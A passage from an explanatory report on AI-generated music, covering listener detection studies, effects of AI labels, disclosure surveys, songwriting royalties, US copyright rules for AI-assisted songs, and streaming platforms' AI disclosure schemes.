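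O'Brien's small test for The Verge fits this explanation. He got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. Only one person passed, but the group judged 43 percent of the tracks correctly. Several said one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they took it for a trap and answered that it was real. If the song was AI-generated, they had heard the difference but answered against their first impression.

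A bigger weakness is that the test used only three songs. All three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). With 9,000 listeners, the 97 percent figure is precise for those three clips, but it may not hold for a new country single or a rap track.

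### Tests with more songs

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli et al., 2025) used about 30 songs. The AI songs were Suno tracks that users had shared on Reddit up to February 2025. The human songs were by independent artists and came from a collection that researchers compiled in 2019, before Suno existed. The analysis covers 308 people who recognised Beethoven's Fifth in a check question and hadn't heard any of the songs before. Each person compared four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song.

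Listeners were better at identifying the AI song when the two songs sounded alike. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When the songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics.

These figures overstate listeners' accuracy because they exclude the answers "both", "neither" and "I can't say", which made up 43 percent of the total and were all wrong or undecided. Across all pairs, 57 percent of answers named one song, and 60 percent of those were right, so about a third of all answers were correct.

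Radio listeners have no similar human recording to compare a song with, so the result for random pairs is probably the better guide to ordinary listening. Suno has released several new models since these songs appeared, including v5.5 and v6, and their output is probably harder to recognise.

Playing an instrument helped. In the researchers' statistical model, people who had played for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as people with less than a year's practice, which is the difference between being right 50 percent of the time and about 78 percent. Formal music education didn't help. Listeners did better if they already knew about AI music services, or if they paid attention to the voice or to technical aspects of the sound. Older listeners did worse.

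Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, removed those clues. They played 18 short melodies to 71 music students. Some melodies came straight from a generator that one of the researchers had built from his own vocal works, some were generator output that he had revised, and he had written the rest himself. The students had to choose among three answers, so guessing would make them right 33 percent of the time:

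| Who made the melody | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI | 31% |
| AI, revised by the composer | 37% |
| The composer alone | 45% |

So even trained musicians were close to guessing, except that they recognised the human melodies somewhat more often. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Experienced players may be good at noticing flaws in a recording, such as a grainy voice or an odd mix, but a bare melody has no such flaws. If so, people have little chance of recognising a generated composition once a human band has recorded it. This study used a small custom generator, not Suno, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial songs.

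The students also rated each melody on a seven-point scale. On average, the human melodies scored 4.25 and the AI ones 3.82, a gap of 0.43. Melodies that students believed were written by a person scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than those they believed were AI-generated, even among the AI-generated melodies alone. Believing that a person wrote a melody may make people like it more, or the students may have liked a melody first and then assumed that a person wrote it. To find out which comes first, researchers have to control what people believe.

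### The same music with a different label

In the cleanest experiments, everyone hears the same audio, and only what they are told about its origin differs. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies, including several of this kind. Shank and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early work, before most people had heard of AI music generators. Ansani, Dunham and Chia, each with colleagues, published experiments in 2025, as did Wu and Holmes in 2026.

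| Study | Listeners | Music | Effect of saying it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues | 1,359, in five experiments | Human-composed electronic and classical excerpts | Lower liking for classical, no consistent loss for electronic |
| Ansani and colleagues | 120 | Classical piano performances | Lower liking, quality and engagement |
| Dunham and colleagues | 422, in two experiments | The same music under both descriptions | Lower appreciation and emotional intensity |
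| Chia and colleagues | 64 | Eight AI-generated pop songs | No general loss, and higher ratings for positive emotion |
| Wu and Holmes | 300 in the labelling experiment | Instrumental pieces, some human and some AI | Listeners imagined fewer stories and were less absorbed in them |

Genre probably explains part of the disagreement. People already associate electronic music with machines, so an AI label may not lower their opinion of it, whereas they expect a classical piece to express someone's intentions. He and Sun consider this explanation provisional because nobody measured those expectations directly. Beliefs about creativity may matter too. In the experiments by Dunham and colleagues, the label had a stronger negative effect among people who regard creativity as uniquely human.

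The evidence on pop is contradictory. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with AI-generated and human songs in which only some listeners were told which were which. On average, people liked the AI songs better. When they knew that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less to do so. This drop came mainly from pop listeners. In a separate study of electronic dance music, labeling songs as AI made no difference.

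Chia and colleagues, by contrast, found no drop in listeners' willingness to replay or buy pop songs. But an experiment with only 64 people rating songs under both labels will often miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so both results are compatible with a modest penalty for pop. He and Sun's table lists no experiment on country or hip-hop, the two genres in which Rolling Stone's and Harding's sources described the most AI use.

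Listeners may also enjoy an AI song without wanting to support it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) summarises three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music. After hearing up to a minute of a song, they rated it as highly when it was labelled as AI as when it was labelled as human-made. But they were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse a song with the AI label, for example by replaying it, sharing it or exploring the artist's other work.

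This could help explain how "Rubberz" stayed in the charts while so many people mocked it. A listener can enjoy a song in the car and still not want to recommend it to a friend. If that's common, an artist who admits to using AI will notice the reluctance in comments and word of mouth before it shows up in streams. Someone who has never heard the song has only the AI label to go by, and will probably judge it more harshly than someone who already likes it.

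### What people say they want

The most consistent survey result is support for labels. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 80 percent agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labelled, and 73 percent of people who use streaming services wanted to know if a service was recommending it. Ipsos questioned another 9,000 people for the 2026 edition, and Wendel reports that 80 percent wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Support was highest in France, at 88 percent for labelling fully generated tracks and 90 percent for AI-assisted ones.

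Deezer benefits from these results, since it sells a detector and advertises itself as a pioneer of labelling. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a label, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show how much they care. But support is so broad and stable from year to year that wording the question differently would be unlikely to turn it into opposition.

According to RouteNote's *Are listeners ready for AI music*, 42 percent of Americans in a Luminate survey said they would be less interested in a song if it had an AI label, and about a quarter said they would be more interested. Rareform Audio's *Music Industry Proposes New AI Labels for Streaming Platforms* almost certainly misreports this result when it cites an unnamed study in which 42 percent of people were less interested in a song "after learning" that its makers had used generative AI. The Luminate respondents were predicting their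 reactions, not reporting how they felt after learning about a song they knew, and Edelblum and Poe's participants predicted their own reactions badly.

Other Luminate results are similar. Interspace Music's *Luminate Study* reports that, of 1,758 people who had heard of generative AI, 38 percent were less interested and 28 percent were more interested. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) puts those shares at 44 and 24 percent for September 2025. Michigan Public reports that net interest, the share more interested minus the share less interested, fell from −13 to −20 percent between May and November 2025. The change was largest among the youngest people. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

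In 2026, attitudes worsened most clearly in the United States. In Deezer's second survey, only 37 percent of Americans called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 percentage points from a year earlier. The changes were smaller worldwide. The share who feared a loss of creativity rose by 3 points to 67 percent, and the share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity fell by 5 points to 61 percent. Brazilians were much more positive than everyone else, with 61 percent calling AI a valuable tool.

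In some surveys, listeners also predict harsher reactions than artists have met so far. MAX, a music marketing company, reports that 35 percent of Gen Z would stop liking a song they enjoy if they found out that AI had made it. But "Rubberz" was climbing Apple's chart weeks after the admission in August, which would be surprising if a third of its young listeners had abandoned it. New listeners could have replaced them, and some existing listeners may never have heard about the admission.

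### What people play

People's answers about their own behaviour aren't entirely consistent. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that 43 percent of streaming users in the 2026 survey said they would skip a fully AI-generated song. Since 61 percent said they would listen to such music at least once, a few percent must have said both.

Many also have AI-generated songs in their playlists without knowing it. In the same survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet nearly 57 percent of October's newcomers to Deezer had at least one such track, up from the 43 percent Deezer (2026) reported in June. If the newcomers are typical of streaming users, at least 31 percent of users (74 + 57 − 100) have an AI-generated track but believe they don't.

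That comparison is imperfect because the newcomers and the survey respondents are different people, and because one forgotten track among hundreds is enough to put someone in the 57 percent. The count is also sensitive to detector errors. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in 1,000, 39 percent of people with 500 human-made tracks would appear to have at least one AI song. The gap between belief and reality probably exists, but it could be smaller than Deezer's figures suggest.

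AI-generated tracks account for a tiny share of listening on Deezer and Apple Music, but this mostly shows that people rarely come across them, rather than that people stop listening when they learn about the AI. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, and most of them come from unknown artists, whose songs usually get few plays even when no AI is involved.

Openly AI-made acts are a better test. Xania Monet's songs had more than 7 million streams a week in September 2025 and fewer than 3 million by March 2026, according to Luminate data in news247awareness' *Interest in AI-Assisted Music Declines* (2026), a repost of a news story. Luminate sees a pattern in which controversy attracts listeners who don't become fans. That's plausible, but many human acts also fade after a first hit, and the story doesn't compare Monet with any of them.

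Deezer could provide much better evidence, because it began labelling fully AI-generated tracks in June 2025. It could take songs that already had an audience and compare the change in their plays after the label appeared with the change for similar unlabelled songs over the same period. This would measure how people respond to a label without relying on their predictions.

### When AI did only part of the work

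Partial use of AI is harder to hear. In a study included in He and Sun's review, Rigole and colleagues asked 57 people to identify human, fully AI-generated and co-created tracks, and the co-created ones were particularly difficult. The sample was small and the tracks weren't closely matched, but the result is consistent with Chang and Jing's finding that music students could barely identify melodies that a composer had revised.

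What people will accept depends on which part AI did. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54 percent considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 percent considered it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master. The German results that Schwarzkopp reports include a question about singing:

| What the favourite artist does | Answer in Germany |
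|---|---|
| Uses a voice that isn't their own | 57% unacceptable |
| Releases a full song with little human involvement | 54% unacceptable |
| Uses AI in production, such as mixing or mastering | 43% acceptable |

With about 1,000 respondents, the difference between 57 and 54 percent could be due to chance. Germans object to a borrowed voice about as much as to an entire generated song, even though the voice is only one part of a recording. So a songwriter can't assume that people will mind less because AI did less. A generated lead vocal could bother them more than generated drums, bass and guitar combined, since many fans think of the voice as the artist.

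An older result supports this. Ansani and colleagues used classical piano pieces composed by people, and told listeners that either a pianist or an AI piano was playing. People liked the music less when they were told it was played by AI, even though the composition was human in both cases. A song written by a person and sung by Suno also combines human composition with AI performance, although pop fans may not react as classical listeners do.

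Luminate found that Americans view partial use of AI, such as for lyrics or vocals, less negatively than fully generated music. Other surveys combine the two. Bain's *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star* reports that 62 percent of American consumers would be less likely to engage with music that AI generated "in whole or in part", or wouldn't engage with it at all. That figure doesn't show how many would object if only the bass line were generated.

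Most people seem to want to know about partial use, since 80 percent favour labels on AI-assisted music. Deezer can't yet reliably provide that information. In November 2026 it announced a filter, due the following month, that would let listeners remove fully AI-generated songs from search results but not AI-assisted ones. Its chief executive told Reuters that AI-assisted songs are harder to detect (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter*).

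Researchers could test how much each kind of AI use matters to listeners by playing the same recording to several groups. They would tell one group nothing and tell the others that AI made the demo, the guitar part, the vocals, or everything. "Say La V" would suit the demo comparison because its history is public, so researchers would not have to lie to participants. One group would be told only that Joe Nichols recorded the song, and another would also be told that the writers had pitched it to him with a demo made with Suno.

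## What does undisclosed AI use do to credits, royalties and copyright?

Songwriters who don't disclose their use of AI imply to co-writers, publishers and collecting societies that people wrote the whole song. That is usually true if a generator only made the demo, though the singers and musicians who would otherwise have performed on it lose money. If the generator wrote the tune, the songwriter may be collecting royalties on music that US copyright law doesn't protect.

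### How writers divide a song

Writers normally agree on splits, the percentage of the song each person owns, at the end of a session or soon after. Many record them on a split sheet, along with the writers' names. Without an agreement, US law presumes that joint authors own equal shares, even if one did most of the work. By custom, Nashville writers usually divide a song equally among everyone in the room. In pop and hip-hop, people argue more about who contributed what, and the producer who built the track often gets half.

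BMI, an American performing rights organisation, doesn't let its members register an AI company as a writer, so the human writers divide all the shares in a song among themselves, however much of it a generator produced.

Suppose three people write a song that earns $90,000 in songwriting income (an invented figure that ignores the publisher's cut) and split it equally, so each receives $30,000. If one of them had instead written the words at home and used an AI generator for the rest, she could have registered herself as the only writer and claimed all $90,000. The other two would have lost $60,000 between them, probably without knowing it.

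Most songs earn almost nothing, so the odds of success matter too. If three people have a 3 percent chance of writing that $90,000 song, each can expect $900 from the session (0.03 × $30,000). A writer working alone with a generator needs only a 1 percent chance to expect the same amount (0.01 × $90,000). Solo songs can therefore be much less likely to succeed and still pay better on average. This helps explain why writers told Michelle Lewis in private that they liked not having to split their copyright.

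Who loses income depends largely on whether the software supplied the arrangement or the melody. If it supplied the arrangement, the person who would have built the track and the guitarist lose their fees, but not royalties, because they normally own none of the song. A generated melody replaces the work of a co-writer, who would have owned a share. In hip-hop, a generated beat can replace a producer who would have taken half, or $45,000 in this example.

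Hidden AI use can also shift money within a writing team. Suppose two people write the words and a third arrives with a melody from Suno, which she says she hummed in the car. Equal splits give her $30,000. If the other two had known, they might have asked for half the song each, so her secret costs each of them $15,000. (In Nashville they might not have asked, because the custom there rewards people for being in the room.)

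### The people who made the demo

The demo fee, $500 to $1,000 in Nashville, comes on top of the lost splits. It is small compared with $60,000, but writers pay it for many songs that fail.

If a generator replaced 120 demos at $500 each, the price Maggie Reaves used to pay, singers, players and track guys would lose $60,000, as much as the two missing co-writers lose on the hit. The real loss from any one writer is probably lower, because musicians lose a fee only when the writer would otherwise have hired them. Reaves had to save up for her demos, so she presumably didn't buy 120 a year.

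There is little evidence of how much work has disappeared. The Decoder, citing Rolling Stone, reports that demo musicians and studio assistants are getting fewer and fewer jobs. The market for stock music, which smaller TV productions use, is reportedly practically "toast". Harding's article supports the claim about demos, since Reaves and others described using Suno for work they used to pay people to do. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on Spotify and AI, explains the pressure behind this: a generator produces music almost instantly, while people may need days or weeks to make a song. That difference in speed doesn't show how many sessions have been lost, and nobody seems to have published a count.

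The musicians' union could probably produce a better estimate, because employers file paperwork for union sessions. A sharp fall in demo filings since Suno appeared would be stronger evidence than interviews. However, the filings wouldn't include cash jobs, and a fall could also have older causes, since single producers with computers were already replacing demo bands before AI music generators existed.

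Junior writers may lose career opportunities as well as money. They build careers partly by writing with people who already have hits, which puts their names on songs and introduces them to publishers. An established writer who finishes songs alone has fewer co-writing sessions to offer. Studio assistants have a similar problem, since they learn the job and meet producers at sessions that may no longer take place.

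But generators also help newcomers who could never afford demos. For $96 a year, an unknown writer can pitch a song that sounds about as finished as an established writer's, and Lewis said many songwriters had found the tools "very empowering". It's unclear which effect is larger. If publishers get so many polished demos that they open only emails from people they know, newcomers could end up worse off.

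### What US copyright protects

US copyright law protects only what a person created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites court rulings that applied this rule. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a monkey couldn't register a copyright in photos it took. In an earlier case, the same court held that a book its publishers attributed to spiritual beings could be protected only if people had selected and arranged its contents.

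Courts have also upheld the rule in its first major AI case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his software had made on its own. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* reports.

Thaler's case was fairly easy because he didn't claim to have made the picture himself. Songwriters nearly always contribute something, so the Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI and copyright is more useful to them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human determined enough of its expressive elements. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report* (2025) lists the four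 kinds of human contribution covered in the report: writing prompts, feeding in one's own expressive work, modifying and arranging the output, and using AI to help one's own creative process.

Prompts are the weakest basis for claiming authorship. The report's central finding, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), is that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. The 2023 guidance compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who types "90s country, male vocal" has requested a song, but the software determines the notes. Follow-up prompts don't change this, because the software still determines how to carry them out.

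A writer's own material counts for much more. In one of the report's examples, AI turned a hand-drawn sketch into a realistic picture. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* explains that the Office thought the artist's copyright still covered the parts of the sketch that people could recognise in the result. The same should apply to a voice memo. When Patrick Irwin and his co-writers uploaded "Hold On To You" to Suno, they kept their rights in the words and melody that came back but gained none in the drums and guitars that Suno had added.

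A pending case could make it easier to claim copyright in work generated from prompts. Jason Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and he sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. He used more than 600 prompts and compares the software to a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), the government argued that writing prompts and picking a favourite result didn't make him the author, however much effort he put in.

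The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in *Allen v. Perlmutter* in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision seems to have followed. No American court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who owns a partly generated song. If Allen wins, a songwriter who spent days refining a melody through prompts would have a better claim to own it, but one who used Suno's first output probably wouldn't.

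### What a songwriter has to tell the Copyright Office

Copyright exists as soon as somebody writes a song down or records it. But an American songwriter has to register the song, or at least try to, before suing over it, and one who registers early can claim up to $150,000 in statutory damages for a wilful infringement. The registration form is one of the few places where songwriters have to disclose partial AI use.

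Applicants must disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is more than *de minimis*, or trivial. Officials explained where the line falls in a webinar, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). They ask whether the AI's part would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it. If it would, the applicant has to exclude it. The officials worked through several invented examples:

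- A novelist asks AI for plot ideas and dialogue but uses none of its text in the book. She doesn't have to disclose anything.
- An author of a rhyming children's book gets stuck six or seven times and has AI write two lines each time. He has to exclude those lines.
- A record company uses AI to isolate Elvis Presley's voice on an old recording, remove noise and convert it to stereo. It then adds new human musicians. It doesn't have to mention the AI.

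The rhyming book is the closest to songwriting. A lyricist who took a dozen lines from a chatbot would presumably have the same duty to report them to the government, though few people in a writing session would think to do so. Changing "love" to "light" is almost certainly too trivial to report.

A phrase like "some text generated by AI" is enough for the disclosure, and applicants don't have to list every use. They can also register the human version before they add any AI. A songwriter could register the voice memo without mentioning AI in the application, then generate a demo from it.

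Disclosing AI use rarely prevents copyright registration. In June 2023, when Copyright Office officials knew of fewer than 100 claims that disclosed AI use, they said disclosure only occasionally led to a refusal. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works that people had made using AI.

But the exclusion also goes into a public record, partly so that other people can see which parts of the work are unprotected. A lyricist who writes "music generated by AI" on the form tells everyone that the tune is free to use. If she says nothing, people will assume she owns it and ask for permission, so she has a financial reason to stay silent even if no fan or colleague would mind the AI.

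Lying on the form is risky, though. The Office can cancel a registration if it learns the applicant omitted essential information. In a lawsuit, a court can disregard the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court protected applicants who make honest mistakes about the facts or the law. Section 506(e) also sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement about a material fact, a small penalty compared with losing a lawsuit over a hit song.

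Allen's dispute suggests how the second condition might apply to songs. The Office refused to register his picture because he claimed the whole image, and says it would have registered his own changes if he had excluded what Midjourney made. A songwriter who claims words and music when Suno generated the music is likewise asking for a registration that the Office would refuse if it knew. She can correct it with a supplementary registration, but that would have a later date, and a court would have to decide which date applies.

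The Copyright Office is unlikely to discover undisclosed AI use by itself. It registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and learned that the artwork was AI-generated only when the author announced it on social media. It then cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one. Allen hadn't disclosed his AI use either, but the Office knew about it because his prize had made the news, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. A songwriter who keeps quiet about using AI will probably get her registration certificate. She risks exposure if she sues someone for copying the song, because the other side's lawyers can demand her session files and Suno account history.

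### Who owns what in three songs

Under these rules, three typical uses of a generator lead to very different results:

| Song | Composition | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| Human song with an AI demo, which a band then re-records | The writers own all of it | The label or artist owns the release. Nobody owns what AI added to the demo. |
| Human lyric on an AI melody | The lyricist owns the words. Nobody owns the tune. | A human performance has protection. A wholly generated one generally doesn't. |
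| Human rap over an AI-made soul sample | The rapper owns the words. Nobody owns the sample's music. | Copyright covers the rapper's performance and the producer's own work, but not the raw sample. |

As far as anyone has said, "Say La V" belongs in the first row, so its writers had no generated sound to disclose or exclude.

The first row is more complicated if the band copies something Suno generated, as Kenny Chesney reportedly asked his musicians to do. The band's performance is human, but playing generated notes on a real guitar presumably doesn't make anyone the author of those notes. If the part is substantial enough to belong to the composition, the writers should exclude it when they register the song. That partly answers Reaves' question about what to do with a lead line from Suno, but leaves open how to divide the money. A writer can also run into this problem without using Suno.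 *Songwriting 2.0* points out that Logic Pro, Apple's recording software, includes "session players" that generate instrumental parts to follow a track.

In the second row, the lyricist can stop people from copying her words but not from putting their own words to the tune. Lauren Christy's demo for the "big star" could belong here if she entered only lyrics and chords, since a common chord progression rarely has copyright protection by itself. If she sang the melody into the software, the song belongs in the first row. The song might sound the same either way, so a publisher would have to ask her what she entered.

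Buyers will sometimes pay for music despite weak ownership rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026) notes that Xania Monet, an R&B act that combines human-written lyrics with Suno-generated vocals and instruments, attracted a $3 million record deal. A label may value the lyrics, the name and the audience enough to accept that others can copy much of the sound.

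Suno can't solve the ownership problem by contract. Its terms give paying subscribers whatever rights it has in their output, but they don't guarantee that any copyright exists. The technology executive Hunter Hillman quotes these terms in Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) and concludes that Suno remains the author of the songs it generates. That seems wrong under the Copyright Office's approach, in which purely generated material has no author and therefore no copyright for Suno to keep or give away.

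The soul sample has a similar weakness. The exclusivity that the publisher Eric Olson values in generated samples may not last once the record is a hit. Another producer could use stem separation to extract the sample and build a new track on it. The first producer could object only if the copy included some of his own work, such as the way he cut up and rearranged the sample.

A generated sample can also turn out to resemble a real song, and the song's owner can then demand payment from the producer, who has no licence. The producer therefore saves on clearance only if the generator hasn't copied anything, which the producer can't easily check.

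### What the collecting societies ask

Writers get paid through collecting societies, whose rules are looser than the Copyright Office's. On October 28, 2025, ASCAP, BMI and their Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, announced that they would accept songs that people wrote partly with AI, according to BMI (2025). They still refuse songs that AI wrote entirely. BMI had previously told members that it couldn't register partly generated works or pay for them. Writers therefore had a good reason to hide a generated melody, because admitting to it could have lost them the royalties on the whole song.

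Most songwriters currently don't have to disclose their use of AI. SOCAN, for example, tells members that they don't have to say how they used it. Members decide for themselves whether a song came from their own skill and judgement, though SOCAN warns that slightly changing generated output probably isn't enough. It also confirms that using an AI singer on a demo doesn't affect the song's registration. If SOCAN suspects that AI wrote an entire song, it holds the royalties until it has investigated.

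BMI requires more of its members, who must warrant under its *Work Registration Terms and Conditions* that a human wrote or co-wrote the song and that the song is eligible for registration with the Copyright Office. But a member who wrote the lyrics and generated the tune with Suno can truthfully promise both.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) pays songwriters for streams and downloads in the United States. Under the blanket licence that most services use, writers have to register with the MLC to receive these royalties, according to its *Play Your Part*. The MLC bars songs generated entirely by AI too, but doesn't assess whether a particular song contains enough human work.

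In April 2023 the Copyright Office wrote to the MLC that songs without human authorship don't qualify for the royalties the MLC distributes. It advised the MLC to hold the money in suspicious cases while it investigates, for example by checking the copyright registration for a disclaimer (Levi, Morgan and Neal, 2023, *US Copyright Office Guidance on Royalty Eligibility of Musical Works*). The Trichordist's *Copyright Office Authorized a Star Chamber at the MLC* quotes the letter and objects to giving the MLC this power. If the MLC does check registrations, applicants who disclosed their AI use will be the easiest to find, because their disclaimers are on record.

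Germany's GEMA introduced a tick box to prevent fraud. According to its *Confirm work not created exclusively by AI*, members tick the box if they created a work entirely or partly without AI. The box doesn't distinguish between a member who wrote every note and one who wrote only the lyrics.

So the lyricist in the $90,000 example probably isn't breaking any society's rules by collecting the full amount, even though she owns only the words. BMI might even credit her for instrumental performances, because it may not distinguish them from sung versions with the same title.

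If a member hides a song's use of a public-domain melody, one that nobody owns any more, BMI can reduce the payment to a percentage of the normal rate. Nobody owns a generated melody either, but BMI's rules on AI contain no similar provision.

A recording can earn money even when its composition can't. The music publisher Sentric says in *Why can a recording created with AI sometimes be distributed* that it can't register an entirely AI-generated composition, because collection societies require a human songwriter. The recording may still go to streaming services if the generator meets the music distributor Believe's rules, which include training on licensed data.

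### Contracts, and who pays if the truth comes out

Publishing contracts usually require writers to warrant that a song is original, that they own it and that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If one of these promises is false, the writer typically has to cover the publisher's losses. Artists and producers take on much the same obligations in recording contracts.

Many of these promises date from before AI music generators, and it's unclear what "original" means in them. A melody from Suno may qualify if the word means that the writer didn't copy the song, but not if it means that she created it. A promise that she owns the whole song is harder to defend, because it's false if nobody owns the melody.

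Contract clauses that mention AI could remove this doubt. In Bloomberg Government, two lawyers at Brown Rudnick advise artists and writers to look for contract terms on new technologies, and to agree in writing on labelling and disclosure. Most of their advice is about stopping other companies from training AI on an artist's work, whereas publishers worry about whether they can own what a writer delivers. A clause banning all AI would also forbid AI noise removal, while one about generated words, melodies and performances would cover the uses that affect ownership. Contracts are private, so it's difficult to know how many include either kind of clause.

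Writers who use generators should probably keep proof of what they did themselves. Venable's *We Need a Taxonomy* (2026) argues that AI tools should help people preserve this evidence. For a song like "Hold On To You", the original voice memo would provide most of it, because it records the melody before it went into Suno.

Suppose the lyricist has already sold her $90,000 song to a publisher when it comes out that the tune is from Suno. She can probably keep the royalties she received from BMI, since she wrote the words. But the publisher owns less than it thought, and an advertiser that wants only the tune no longer needs a licence. If the advertiser would have paid $20,000 (also an invented figure), the writer and the publisher lose that income.

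The publisher can then try to recover its loss from the writer, perhaps by deducting it from her future royalties. If she doesn't earn any, the publisher is likely to bear most of the loss, even though she broke the promise.

The consequences are worse if Suno also generated the lyrics. BMI can then remove the song, take back royalties it has already paid and end the writer's membership. The MLC can also hold her streaming income. For a songwriter with a large catalogue, losing membership could cost far more than the song earned.

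Hidden AI use can hurt co-writers who didn't know about it. If two people wrote the words and a third secretly brought a melody from Suno, all three own shares in a song whose tune isn't protected by copyright. The two lyricists might sue the third writer for misleading them, but a simple split sheet usually lists percentages and has no terms about AI.

Hiding AI use from the publisher may protect the copyright registration. A publisher that fills in the form believing its writer composed the music hasn't knowingly given false information. A court might decide that the writer's knowledge counts, especially if she helped with the application. Even if the registration remains valid, anyone accused of copying a generated melody can still argue that nobody owns it because no human wrote it.

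The demo singers and players can't recover anything in any of these cases, because they have no contract for a session that never happened. Disclosing the use of Suno doesn't change what the songwriter owes them.

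## What do platforms and the record industry ask artists to disclose?

The Copyright Office asks about AI when a songwriter registers a song, but few listeners will look up the answer. Streaming services can tell listeners directly, and three disclosure schemes emerged during 2026: Spotify's AI credits, Apple Music's Transparency Tags, and a pair of labels that the record industry proposed. Only Apple calls disclosure mandatory. All three schemes rely mainly on artists, record companies and distributors to report AI use truthfully, and none covers the use of AI to make a demo of a human-written song that a band then re-records.

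Spotify has also introduced a badge for artists who don't exist, which is easy to confuse with its AI credits. The four differ as follows:

| Scheme | What triggers it | Who declares | What listeners see | If nobody declares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify AI credits | AI filled a whole role, such as vocalist | The artist, through a participating distributor | A line in the song credits, on mobile only | Nothing happens |
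| Spotify AI Persona | A realistic but invented human artist | The artist, or Spotify itself | A badge on the profile, in search and in playlists | Spotify can add the badge |
| Apple Transparency Tags | AI made a "material portion" of the recording, composition, artwork or video | The record company or distributor | "Made With AI" labels, promised for late 2026 | Apple assumes there was no AI |
| AI-Generated and AI-Assisted labels | Generative AI in the sound recording | The artist, record company or distributor | An icon on the track, if the service adopts the labels | Nothing happens |

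### Spotify's AI credits

Whoever delivers a track to a streaming service also sends a data file with details such as its title, writers and performers. For independent artists, a distributor such as DistroKid usually does both. DDEX, a standards body for the music business, sets a common format for these files, and the format now has a place for AI disclosures.

Spotify said in September 2025 that it would support the new standard, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. Its AI credits launched in beta on April 16, 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor. We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026) points out that this required no new system, because the AI information is sent with the ordinary credits.

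Each AI credit applies to one role on a track. Spotify tells distributors they can send one for any role that AI filled completely, such as lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer. Spotify also lets several contributors share a role, and Josh Fawaz's credits for "Like a Prayer" listed both him and generative AI for the drums. A songwriter who took half her lyrics from a chatbot could therefore choose to list it as her co-lyricist, but she might reasonably conclude that she has nothing to declare because AI didn't write all the lyrics.

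To see the song credits, listeners have to open them in the mobile app or scroll down while the track is playing. Nothing appears on the artist's profile and the track has no label, so somebody who listens on a laptop or in the car probably won't see the credits.

Artists face no penalty for not disclosing AI use, and they don't have to update songs they have already released. Spotify warns listeners on its *AI Credits* help page that "the absence of AI credits doesn't mean AI wasn't used on a song". It also advises distributors to ask for the information in a "neutral and supportive tone", which suggests it knows artists are nervous about giving it.

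Spotify said its AI disclosures were meant to build trust, not to push tracks with disclosures down the rankings or punish artists who use AI responsibly, according to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*. On an earnings call in February, its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, compared AI to electric guitars and synthesizers. "Spotify should not decide what kind of tools you are allowed to use," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* He added that listeners would like to know which tools artists had used, so Spotify was working on a way to show them.

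Spotify says in its instructions that the credits are voluntary but that this may change. They were still optional in August, and there is no sign that Spotify has made them compulsory since.

### AI Personas

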